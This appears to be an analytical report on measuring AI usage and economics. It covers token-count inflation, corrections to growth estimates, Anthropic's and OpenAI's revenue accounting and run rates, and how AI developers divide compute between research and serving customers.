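How widely tokenmaxxing spread is disputed. Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, but Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, talked with more than 50 corporate customers and concluded that the stories about Uber and Meta were overstated. They blamed poor incentives at those two companies and didn't find the same incentives elsewhere. They found that companies now commonly set AI budgets, from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month, and were switching staff to cheaper default models. Customers have some reason to describe their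 own spending as sensible, but 50 conversations are better evidence about ordinary companies than a few famous leaderboards. Tokenmaxxing probably inflated token counts at several very large technology firms in the first half of 2026 without driving growth everywhere.

### Computing effort or work done?

The Decoder concluded that Google's figure of 1.3 quadrillion tokens, which Pichai had highlighted at a company event, mostly measured computing effort and was little evidence of practical value. Writing about the agent boom, 凤凰网 takes nearly the opposite view, that token counts measure how deep the work is that AI does for people, rather than how many people use it.

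The Decoder's argument is stronger for any single task. If one agent fixes a bug in 100 steps and another needs 200, the second reads almost four times as many tokens for the same fix, because each step rereads the earlier ones. The Chinese article's argument has some merit across many tasks, because nobody could give a model a 100-step job until models could finish some of them. A rising total might therefore come from longer jobs or from less efficient ones, and we can't distinguish the two from the total alone.

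### How much of the growth is underlying demand?

*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) tries to separate demand from inflated counts. Satoshi Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, asks whether demand will grow fast enough to pay for the data centers that companies plan to build. He reads the public figures as showing growth of four to seven times a year, but after five corrections he puts underlying growth at "plausibly" two to three times a year. He gives no number for any single correction, so the result is a judgment rather than a calculation. He credits the critique of the figures to review comments from ChatGPT.

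Matsuoka puts OpenRouter at about 5 trillion tokens a week in spring 2025, which implies four- to sixfold growth by May 2026. That starting figure looks too high. The platform processed 127 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025, an average of only 2.4 trillion a week, and it was still at 5.4 trillion a week that December. Its growth was therefore much faster than he estimated.

It helps to ask what a correction has to do to lower a growth rate. If *s*₀ is the share of tokens to leave out at the start of the year and *s*₁ the share at the end, then:

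underlying growth = reported growth × (1 − *s*₁) ÷ (1 − *s*₀)

Excluding tokens that don't count lowers measured growth only if their share of the total rises. To bring 5.5-fold growth down to 2.5-fold, that share would have to rise from, say, 20% to 64% within the year. Matsuoka's corrections lower the growth figure by very different amounts.

*Supply-injected volume* is his term for AI output that a company chooses to show people who didn't ask for it, such as search summaries. He is right that this volume measures product strategy more than willingness to pay, but it is a weak explanation of recent growth. Customers choose to use Google's APIs, and API traffic stayed at about a quarter of Google's total from October 2025 to May 2026. If unrequested summaries had been driving the growth, that share should have fallen.

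Substitution, meaning the movement of existing work to OpenRouter from elsewhere, fits later data well. From late May to October 2026, OpenRouter's weekly tokens rose almost sixfold, from 31 trillion to about 178 trillion, while Google's API rate rose by about 70%. Cheap open-weight models could account for part of this gap. The correction for substitution applies to marketplaces, not to Google's own figures.

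The subsidy argument is that some use exists only because providers sell below cost, particularly in China's price war. This is plausible, but Matsuoka doesn't estimate how much use would disappear at normal prices. The argument also matters more to people building data centers than to anyone asking whether people find the models useful.

Matsuoka's strongest correction is for agents' tokens, which he says are largely redundant rereading. On OpenRouter's figures, if 85% of agentic tokens are cached, rereading made up roughly 16% of all tokens in December 2025 (85% of 19%) and 67% in November 2026 (85% of 79%). Excluding it multiplies growth by 0.33 ÷ 0.84, or about 0.39. The same factor would reduce Matsuoka's four to seven to 1.6 to 2.7, so this correction alone could account for the whole reduction to two to three. But it would reduce OpenRouter's 46-fold weekly growth only to 18-fold.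 Google's traffic, which includes many search summaries and chats, also probably hasn't shifted towards agents as sharply as OpenRouter's.

An agent has to reread its files to keep track of the task, which is another reason not to treat rereading as the least valuable use of tokens. Cached tokens are cheap, and better software could avoid some of them, but many are necessary.

In his last correction, Matsuoka argues that companies publish token counts when the numbers are spectacular. This seems right, since Google gave no new total in July 2026 and Microsoft has moved from totals to counts of large customers. He also argues that agents took off only in February 2026, so yearly rates calculated in mid-2026 extend the steepest part of a curve. That is a reason to distrust forecasts, but it doesn't reduce the growth that had already happened.

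He also argued that companies had switched from maximizing token use to minimizing it in the second quarter of 2026, and that even his figure of two to three times should be treated as an upper bound until two more quarters of data came in. Most of that data is now available. Google's API rate grew about 2.3-fold in the six months to April 2026 and about twofold in the next six, a mild slowdown. OpenRouter's weekly tokens grew eightfold between late May and late November. Its agentic requests also kept getting longer, although he had expected companies to trim their prompts.

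Matsuoka recognized that gross growth like this can't refute an estimate of underlying growth. In his framework, companies that trim their prompts use fewer tokens per task, while the number of tasks can keep rising. He proposed tracking tokens per task and dollars per task every month. The dollar figures are partly public, but no company publishes the number of tasks its models complete.

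## What does revenue add to token counts?

For a provider that bills by usage, revenue is the number of tokens it sells times their average price:

revenue = paid tokens × average price per token

Revenue therefore weights each token by what the buyer paid for it, so cached tokens add much less to revenue than to a token count. On OpenRouter, the average uncached input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and the average output token costs 28 times as much. Applying those ratios to the 52-minute Codex session that Willison recorded gives:

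| | Share of tokens | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 97.5% | 77% |
| New input | 2.1% | 13% |
| Output | 0.4% | 10% |

Rereading still accounts for most of the cost, but new input and output now make up almost a quarter of it instead of 2.5%.

Weighting tokens by price also makes agents look less dominant. Agentic keys accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November 2026 but only 54% of spending. They made 21% of requests, and on average each of these requests used about 14 times as many tokens as a request from other keys but cost only a little over 4 times as much.

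A payment shows only the minimum that the output was worth to the buyer. A firm that would have paid $50 for a bug fix but gets it for $2 adds only $2 to revenue. Revenue also includes payments for wasted tokens. If staff use tokens just to climb a leaderboard, their employer still pays for them, although a large bill gives the employer a good reason to remove the leaderboard.

### Why the average price fell on OpenRouter

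From early January to late November 2026, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold while spending grew 8.4-fold, so the average price per token fell 84%.

It's tempting to calculate from this how strongly demand responds to price. Economists call this response the price elasticity, and over a large change they can estimate it from logarithms:

elasticity = ln 52 ÷ ln 0.16 ≈ −2.2

At that elasticity, a 10% price cut would raise use by about 26%. But elasticity measures the effect of price alone, and here a lot else changed. Models got better at long tasks, which would have attracted more use even at January's prices. OpenRouter also gained customers who had previously bought tokens elsewhere. Both changes make demand look more sensitive to price than it is.

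The average price can also fall without any provider cutting its prices, because buyers can switch to cheaper models. In late November open-weight models handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens, but closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the spending. A closed-model token therefore cost about ten times as much as an open-weight one. Suppose that ratio had held all year and no model's price had changed. Open-weight models had 31% of tokens in early December 2025, so the average price, in units of the open-weight price, would have been:

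December 2025: 0.69 × 10 + 0.31 × 1 = 7.21

November 2026: 0.22 × 10 + 0.78 × 1 = 2.98

That is a fall of 59% from switching alone. A further fall of 61% from other causes would bring the total to 84%, so switching could account for roughly half the decline in proportional terms. The estimate is rough because the shares include free tokens and the price ratio probably changed during the year.

Caching can lower the average in the same way. At OpenRouter's price ratios, a request that is 99% input and 1% output costs 73% less if 85% of its tokens come from the cache than if none do. Agents reread so much that their growth must have pulled the average down. In the week of January 5, the price per million tokens was $1.00 for agentic keys and $0.82 for human keys. By the week of November 9, it had fallen 88% to $0.12 for agentic keys and 50% to $0.41 for human keys.

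Prices fell less in other parts of the market. YipitData, a data vendor that tracks OpenRouter as well as businesses that buy models through cloud services such as Amazon's Bedrock, found that effective API prices fell only 6% from January to the end of May. Ramp, a corporate spending platform, found a bigger drop later in the year. According to Ramp data reported by Fortune (2026), American businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens at the peak in March and 68 cents by early September, a fall of 41%. The timing explains some of the difference. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models easily, so they probably respond to a cheaper model sooner than companies with cloud contracts.

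Switching to cheaper models makes a drop in spending hard to interpret. In Ramp's data, frontier models, the most capable ones, fell from about 53% of usage in early August to 45% by September. The top 1% of spenders, who provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. If a firm moves routine work to a model that does it equally well for a tenth of the price, revenue falls even though the firm gets as much done. On OpenRouter, weekly spending has lagged behind token growth since early October. OpenRouter suggests customers may be managing costs more urgently as tokenmaxxing loses its appeal.

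### When the same ability gets cheaper

Price per token doesn't fully measure what buyers get for their money, because a better model may need fewer tokens or finish a job that an older one couldn't. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, Epoch AI instead estimated the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score, and found that it falls about 13-fold a year. That cost depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens the model needs.

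Some costs have fallen much faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost fell 750-fold, or at least 80-fold a year.

If prices fell at the 13-fold yearly rate, a customer who kept doing the same work and always switched to the cheapest model capable of it would pay 92% less after a year. A provider's revenue from such customers would stay level only if they bought 13 times as much work of the same quality. Revenue can therefore badly understate growth in use.

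Economists deal with ordinary inflation by dividing spending by a price index. The same method applied here gives:

growth in use at fixed quality = revenue growth × fall in the cost of that quality

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times its revenue a year earlier. Multiplying by 13 gives nearly 160-fold growth, but this is almost certainly too high. Epoch AI's estimate tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score, whereas many of Anthropic's customers pay more for newer models that can do harder work. The calculation treats all that extra spending as if it bought last year's abilities at this year's lowest prices.

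### Anthropic's run rate and its accounts

Much of the evidence on revenue growth comes from run rates. Anthropic's run rate rose from about $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $9 billion a year later and more than $47 billion in May 2026. The company's filings now let readers check these figures against its accounts.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, gives Anthropic's revenue as $386 million for 2024 and $4.585 billion for 2025, and includes figures for the first two quarters of 2026. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on November 2. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, the amendment added third-quarter revenue of $17 billion.

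The fourth quarters take some arithmetic. The original filing put third-quarter revenue at 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, point out, so that quarter brought in about $0.2 billion. For the last quarter of 2025, subtracting the first nine months from the annual total leaves about $2 billion. Multiplying each quarter by four puts it on the same yearly scale as a run rate:

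| Quarter | Revenue | Revenue × 4 | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | about $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion | about $1 billion at the end of the quarter |
| Q4 2025 | about $2.0 billion | $8 billion | $9 billion at the end of the quarter |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $19 billion | |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $46 billion | over $47 billion in May |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $68 billion | |

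The run rates are consistent with quarterly revenue. The two year-end figures are somewhat higher than four times the quarter's revenue, as expected for a growing company, because they describe the end of the quarter rather than its average. The May run rate of $47 billion means about $3.9 billion a month, within 2% of the $3.85 billion a month that Anthropic averaged in the second quarter. The two figures should be close because May is the middle month of that quarter. The run rate was also more accurate than the forecast at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gave projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, about 6% too low.

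Over the full twelve months to June 2026, though, Anthropic earned only about $19.7 billion, or 42% of $47 billion. The size of this gap depends on how fast the company is growing. If revenue rises smoothly by a factor of *g* over a year, then:

run rate at the end of the year ÷ revenue during the year = ln *g* ÷ (1 − 1/*g*)

When revenue doubles, the ratio is about 1.4. Ninefold growth, like Anthropic's from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, gives about 2.5. Anthropic's actual ratio for 2025 was close to 2 because its growth was fastest early in the year, so more of the revenue arrived before the final months.

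As a forecast, however, a run rate understates revenue as long as a company keeps growing. Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was $9 billion, which would have been its 2026 revenue if sales had stayed level. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 alone was $16.3 billion.

Multiplying by twelve also magnifies anything unusual about the month. If a large customer spends an extra $100 million that month on a single project, the run rate rises by $1.2 billion and then drops back. Even with the same sales every day, a run rate based on March is 11% higher than one based on February, because March has 31 days and February has 28. Anthropic avoids this distortion by using 28-day periods for usage-based sales.

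The labels add to the confusion. PitchBook (2026) lists Anthropic's $47 billion as ARR, which usually stands for annual recurring revenue. The term comes from subscription software, where customers often sign up for a year at a time, but most of Anthropic's revenue recurs only if customers keep sending requests.

### Slower growth in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, so its doubling time rose from 2.3 months to 5.4. Growth also slowed in dollars, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

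Lower prices explain a small part of the slowdown. According to the amended filing, as quoted by Nolan, contractual discounts and price cuts on new model versions reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back gives growth of 52% instead of 47%. Customers might have used less at the old prices, so even 52% may be too high. Most of the slowdown must therefore have come from slower growth in the amount customers bought, or from a shift towards cheaper models and tokens.

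Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth to its position relative to its competitors. He thinks the practical quality of its models dropped for a time while OpenAI's Astra impressed users. He also mentions claims that customers use less in the third quarter for seasonal reasons, and he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth. If he is right about the competition, an improvement in one company's AI slowed another's revenue growth. A single company's revenue is then a poor guide to progress in the field, and the combined revenue of several companies would be better.

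### The full price or the developer's share

Combining revenue is difficult, though, because companies record the same kind of sale differently. Many customers buy Claude or GPT models through a cloud provider, which keeps part of the price. With *gross booking*, the developer records the full price as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. With *net booking*, it records only its own share. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $30:

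| | Gross booking | Net booking |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Developer's revenue | $100 | $70 |
| Developer's expense for the provider's cut | $30 | none |
| Left for the developer's other costs | $70 | $70 |

The customer uses the same number of tokens and the developer keeps the same amount of money. If the developer's other costs are $50, it makes a profit of $20 either way. Gross booking gives higher revenue and a lower profit margin, 20% instead of 29%.

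The choice can also distort reported growth. If a customer who used to buy $100 of tokens directly starts buying them through the cloud provider, gross revenue stays at $100 but net revenue drops to $70. An outsider who saw only the net figure might think the customer had cut its usage by 30%.

US accounting rules allow both methods, depending on the developer's role in the sale. An accounting professor quoted in Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, said the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Accountants call a company that sells its own service a principal and a go-between an agent (unrelated to AI agents). Before Anthropic published its accounts, Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that this classification would determine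 whether Anthropic's reported revenue resembled its run rate. Anthropic's filing books cloud sales gross. Second-quarter revenue closely matched the May run rate, which suggests that the run rate was gross too.

OpenAI's figures show how much gross and net revenue can differ. On September 29, 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later she reported a figure of $50 billion. OpenAI normally books certain partner sales net, but it had given investors the higher, gross figure so that they could compare it more directly with Anthropic's.

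On headline figures, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by a wide margin, with annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion against OpenAI's $50 billion. On a gross basis, the two companies were close, because OpenAI's figure was nearly $70 billion. Anthropic was probably still somewhat ahead by the end of September, since its $68 billion is an average over three months of growth.

Assuming the two totals differ only in how they treat partner sales, the $20 billion gap also gives a minimum for the share of those sales that OpenAI's partners keep. If all $70 billion had come through partners, they would have kept 20 ÷ 70, or 29%. Many customers pay OpenAI directly for ChatGPT, so the partners' average share must be higher.

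### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's annualized revenue then levelled off, which changes in booking can't explain. It was almost $50 billion in September, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that it was still about $50 billion by the end of November. That was 20% below what the company had hoped for, which implies a target of about $62 billion. Sales had grown 50% between the second and third quarters.

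Landymore, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, attributes the stall to GPT-6.2's disappointing launch and to customers who weren't spending more. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, also links the stall to GPT-6.2. OpenAI pointed to growth in its advertising business and opportunities in cybersecurity.

Use can grow while revenue stays flat. If OpenAI's average price per token was falling as fast as Ramp's figure did between March and September, it would have dropped about 16% in two months, and customers would have bought about 19% more tokens for the same money. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI hasn't published its average price and much of its revenue doesn't depend on tokens at all.

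OpenAI's method of annualizing revenue makes it a little harder to tell when the stall began. Landymore describes the annualized figure as income from active subscriptions plus a yearly projection of usage, based on recent data. If the recent data cover a whole quarter, the figure will be slow to reflect a change. But two months without growth is a sharp break for a company that had been growing by half in a quarter.

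### Subscriptions and free use

API revenue follows use fairly closely because customers pay for each token. According to Kahn, Anthropic earned about $13.1 billion this way from businesses in the first half of 2026, which leaves about $3.2 billion from everything else, including individual subscriptions.

Subscription revenue mostly reflects how many people think the service is worth the fee. Suppose two subscribers each pay $20 a month, and one uses a million tokens while the other uses 200 million. The first pays $20 per million tokens and the second pays 10 cents. If the heavy user doubles her usage, the provider processes another 200 million tokens and earns nothing more. If the light user cancels, revenue halves and token use barely changes.

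A small share of Anthropic's customers provides most of its revenue. According to figures summarized by the research firm Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 2026. Together they accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, averaging roughly $230 each. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so Anthropic's growth could slow noticeably if any one of them changed suppliers.

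Sacra also reports Anthropic's *net revenue retention*, which helps show whether growth comes from new customers or from existing ones doing more. Token totals don't separate the two. Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group, including those who have since left, paid a year earlier. Anthropic's was about 900%, so its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Companies calculate this figure in different ways, and some count only their larger customers. But since Anthropic's total revenue grew about 12-fold in the year to the third quarter, existing customers probably accounted for most of the increase.

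Free use, such as the free version of ChatGPT or the AI summaries in Google's search results, adds to token counts but earns nothing directly. Ads can bring in money from this use, but advertisers pay to reach readers, so the income depends little on how many tokens an answer took. Anthropic has never sold ads, so its revenue doesn't reflect free use at all.

Revenue also excludes work that people do with open-weight models on their own computers, because they pay for hardware and electricity instead of tokens. A developer's internal use of its own models adds no revenue either, and appears in its accounts only as a cost.

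## How much compute serves customers, and how much goes to research?

AI developers rarely publish how much of their computing power goes to customers and how much to research. Outsiders estimate the split from press reports, leaked accounts and the documents that companies file before selling shares. On the best estimates, research and training took about three-quarters of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024 and roughly half in 2025. At Anthropic they took about 60% in 2025. For 2026, the size of Anthropic's computing bill is much clearer than the split between customers and research.

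### OpenAI

Epoch AI based its estimate for 2024 on press reports that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference. The reports also mentioned $1 billion of research compute whose cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI estimates that all R&D compute cost about $5 billion, which is $1 billion more than the reported training and research figures combined. One year's portion of a $2 billion research cost would explain the difference. The estimate also fits the $6.8 billion cloud bill for 2024 in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), because subtracting inference leaves $5 billion.

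In 2025 the cloud bill rose to $16.3 billion, and Epoch AI assigns about $8 billion of it to R&D. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimate the other half. They cite a report that OpenAI kept 33% of its revenue after paying for inference. On revenue of $13.1 billion, that gives:

inference = 13.1 × (1 − 0.33) ≈ $8.8 billion

Another report they use puts inference at just over $8 billion. Either way, about half the bill is left for R&D.

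The technology news site TechSpot, citing accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron, reports that OpenAI's R&D expense was $19.18 billion in 2025 and its cost of revenue, the direct cost of what a company sells, was $7.5 billion. R&D expense was therefore about two and a half times cost of revenue, but this is not necessarily the ratio between the computing costs of research and of serving customers.

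Both lines include more than computing, though. R&D expense includes researchers' pay, and OpenAI awarded its staff $6 billion of stock that year. Cost of revenue probably includes a payment to Microsoft, which reportedly receives about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, or $2.6 billion in 2025. It seems to exclude the cost of serving people who use ChatGPT for free. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that inference for paying users cost $4.5 billion, so free users account for most of the remaining $4 billion or so of inference spending.

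They suspect that OpenAI counts the cost of serving free users as marketing, because a free product is its main way of advertising. One press report put sales and marketing at $300 million for 2024. A later one put it at $2 billion for the first half of 2025, nearly double the amount for all of 2024. Both can be right if only the later report includes inference for free users. The accounts that TechSpot describes are closer to the later report, with $1.11 billion of sales and marketing in 2024 and $5.73 billion in 2025.

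With these pieces, the 2025 accounts can be roughly reconstructed:

| Line in the accounts | Amount | Likely contents |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | $19.18 billion | About $8 billion of computing, plus pay, stock and other research costs |
| Cost of revenue | $7.5 billion | $4.5 billion of inference for paying users, $2.6 billion for Microsoft, $0.4 billion of other costs |
| Sales and marketing | $5.73 billion | About $4 billion of inference for free users, $1.7 billion of ordinary marketing |

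TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's R&D expense went to Microsoft. If all of that paid for computing, R&D compute cost well over $8 billion, and adding inference brings the total to at least $18.6 billion, more than the whole reported cloud bill. Some of the money may have paid for something else, or the reported bill may be too low. Research may therefore have taken closer to 60% of OpenAI's compute than 50%.

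OpenAI's bill probably also excludes the computing power Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks this could have added up to 25% to OpenAI's total. Since all of it is inference, including the full 25% would reduce a research share of 50% to 40%.

### Anthropic

Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. Epoch AI calculated its inference costs from a reported gross margin of 40%, which means that direct costs took the other 60% of revenue:

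inference = 4.5 × (1 − 0.40) = $2.7 billion

The two amounts total $6.8 billion, the same as the cloud bill reported for that year, and R&D's share is 60%. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative" because they rely on second-hand reports of the accounts. For example, the 40% margin may already deduct the roughly $360 million that Anthropic paid cloud providers as their share of sales. If so, inference cost only about $2.3 billion and R&D's share was 64%.

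Anthropic's compute bill has since grown. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) puts the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

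The filing also includes a ratio that Anthropic calls "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by the cost of computing. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives it for two quarters, and the other figures in this table follow from the half-year total and published growth rates:

| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | about $2.9 billion | about $0.70 |
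| Q1 2026 | about $3.4 billion | about $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | about $9.9 billion | about $1.72 |

Anthropic's third-quarter bill included $5 billion of short-term computing at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). Spending therefore rose faster than computing power.

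These totals and the efficiency ratio both combine research with serving customers. A rise in the ratio could mean that Anthropic serves customers more cheaply, or that it does less research for each dollar of sales. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that the filing doesn't give token volumes, the cost of a token, or how much of the contracted capacity is in use.

Serving customers took 60% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. At the same share, it would have cost $9.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the company's entire computing bill for that period. The share must therefore have fallen, unless the 2025 figure included large costs other than computing.

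The share of Anthropic's compute spending that serves customers may have fallen a long way. Just after the filing, Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* drew attention to a much higher margin. If 85% of revenue was left after paying for customer inference throughout the first half, serving customers would have cost 15% of $16.3 billion, or about $2.4 billion. The other $6.5 billion, 73% of the compute bill, would have gone to research and other internal use, a larger share than in 2025. But companies define margins in many ways, and if this one leaves out the cost of serving free users, as OpenAI's cost of revenue seems to, the research share was lower.

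### Smaller developers and Google

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published more detail when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both spent far more on research than on serving customers:

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | over $8 billion | about 50% |
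| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

A company with few customers can still need a lot of computing power to develop a competitive model, so a high research share may simply mean that sales are small.

How Google divides its compute between customers and research is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI estimates that the AI lab Google DeepMind, including everything that runs its Gemini models, used about 46% of Google's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 32% to 67%. SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training alone at roughly 40%. If both figures were right, only about 6% of Google's chips would be left to run Gemini for all its users, including for search summaries. That seems very low, so DeepMind's total is probably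 higher or its training share lower.

### What research compute buys

Most of the research budget doesn't go into the models that companies release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on R&D compute with the estimated cost of their final training runs. To price a run, they used the number of calculations it needed:

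cost = calculations ÷ (chip's peak calculations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. At 25% utilization, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ calculations takes about 3.4 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 989 trillion calculations a second. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs $6.7 million. At 10% utilization, it costs $16.9 million.

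Developers pay for research before the resulting model comes out, so Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released about three months later:

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

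The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, synthetic training data, tests of ideas before a big run, and models that the companies never released. A developer might try a new training method on a small model, repeat it on larger ones to check that the benefit lasts, and then abandon it. None of this spending adds to the compute used in the final run.

The exact percentages are uncertain. MiniMax's percentage depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without that family of models, its share would be about 12%, although this estimate subtracts the video models' training cost but keeps their experiments in the total. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of calculations than of spending.

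Denain and Wu also tested whether followers spend less on experiments because they can copy what works at the leading companies. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

A company's research compute can grow even when its final training runs get smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

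### Inference without a customer

A lot of research consists of running models, and reinforcement learning is the clearest case. A model makes many attempts at a problem, such as writing a piece of code, and a program or another model scores them. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, even though it is part of a training run.

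A rough calculation shows how much this matters. For each parameter in the model, writing a token takes about two calculations and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains on every attempt once, writing accounts for a quarter of the calculations. But chips usually run less efficiently when they write text. With 10% utilization for writing and 30% for training, the chip time per parameter is proportional to:

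writing: 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20

training: 6 ÷ 0.30 = 20

Half of the chip time in this "training" run then goes to inference. The share is higher if the developer throws away many of the attempts, as it might when most of them fail.

AI developers also run models to write synthetic data and to test a new model's abilities and safety before release. Their staff use agents too. Google's token count for its own developer tools is about 3% of its total, but that count excludes the tokens models produce during training.

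AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI automates AI research, projects that in 2027 the leading company will use 20% of its compute to generate synthetic data and 5–10% to run AI researchers. Another 35% goes to experiments, and training runs and outside customers get about 20% each. Synthetic data and AI researchers together would use more inference than customers do, even without counting any inference inside experiments and training runs.

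The Anthropic and OpenAI estimates above should count most of this inference as research, because they come from budgets, which divide spending on computing by its purpose, either developing models or serving people. Estimates based on the type of calculation would give a higher share for inference.

### Is inference two-thirds of AI compute?

In November 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that inference would take two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026, up from an estimated half in 2025 and a third in 2023. The prediction is often repeated as a fact about current use. It covers AI computing as a whole, so we can't use it to work out how OpenAI or Anthropic divide their chips.

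The difference is large because the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. New chips take time to install, so about 16 million were in operation if the delay averaged three months, or about 12 million if it averaged six.

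OpenAI's 1.7 million or so made up 10–15% of the operating total, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%. The later Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimates for the five largest developers. Dividing them by 16 million gives:

| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of operating total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
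| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38% |

If only 12 million chips were in operation, the same estimates would add up to 51%. But a longer delay would also mean fewer working chips at Google and Meta, so the true share would probably be lower.

The remaining chips run open-weight models, smaller developers' models, and systems for images, biology and robotics. Many also run the systems that select which posts and advertisements people see. Meta attributes much of its growth in 2025 to trillions of AI recommendations a day, and Epoch AI guesses that about half of Meta's chips support such work rather than its frontier lab.

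Deloitte's figure and an even split at the leading developers can therefore both be right. If the five labs have 38% of world compute and use half of it for inference, about 77% of the remaining compute has to go to inference for the overall share to reach two-thirds. Companies that mostly run existing models could easily use that much of their compute for inference.

### How should a developer divide its compute?

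Anthropic typically signs contracts for computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. So its total supply is mostly fixed for the coming months, apart from expensive short-term rentals, and a chip that serves customers can't run an experiment at the same time. To get the most from its supply, a developer should move chips to whichever use would get more value from one more chip, until the two values are equal.

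A simple model makes this more precise. Let *R* be the compute for research and *S* the compute for serving customers, and suppose that:

value of the business = *R*ᵃ × *S*ᵇ

Here *a* is roughly the percentage by which value rises when research compute rises 1%, and *b* is the same for serving. With a fixed total, the best share for research is:

research share = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

If both kinds of compute matter equally, the developer should split its chips evenly. If *b* is twice *a*, research should get a third. In this model, the best split doesn't depend on how many chips the developer has.

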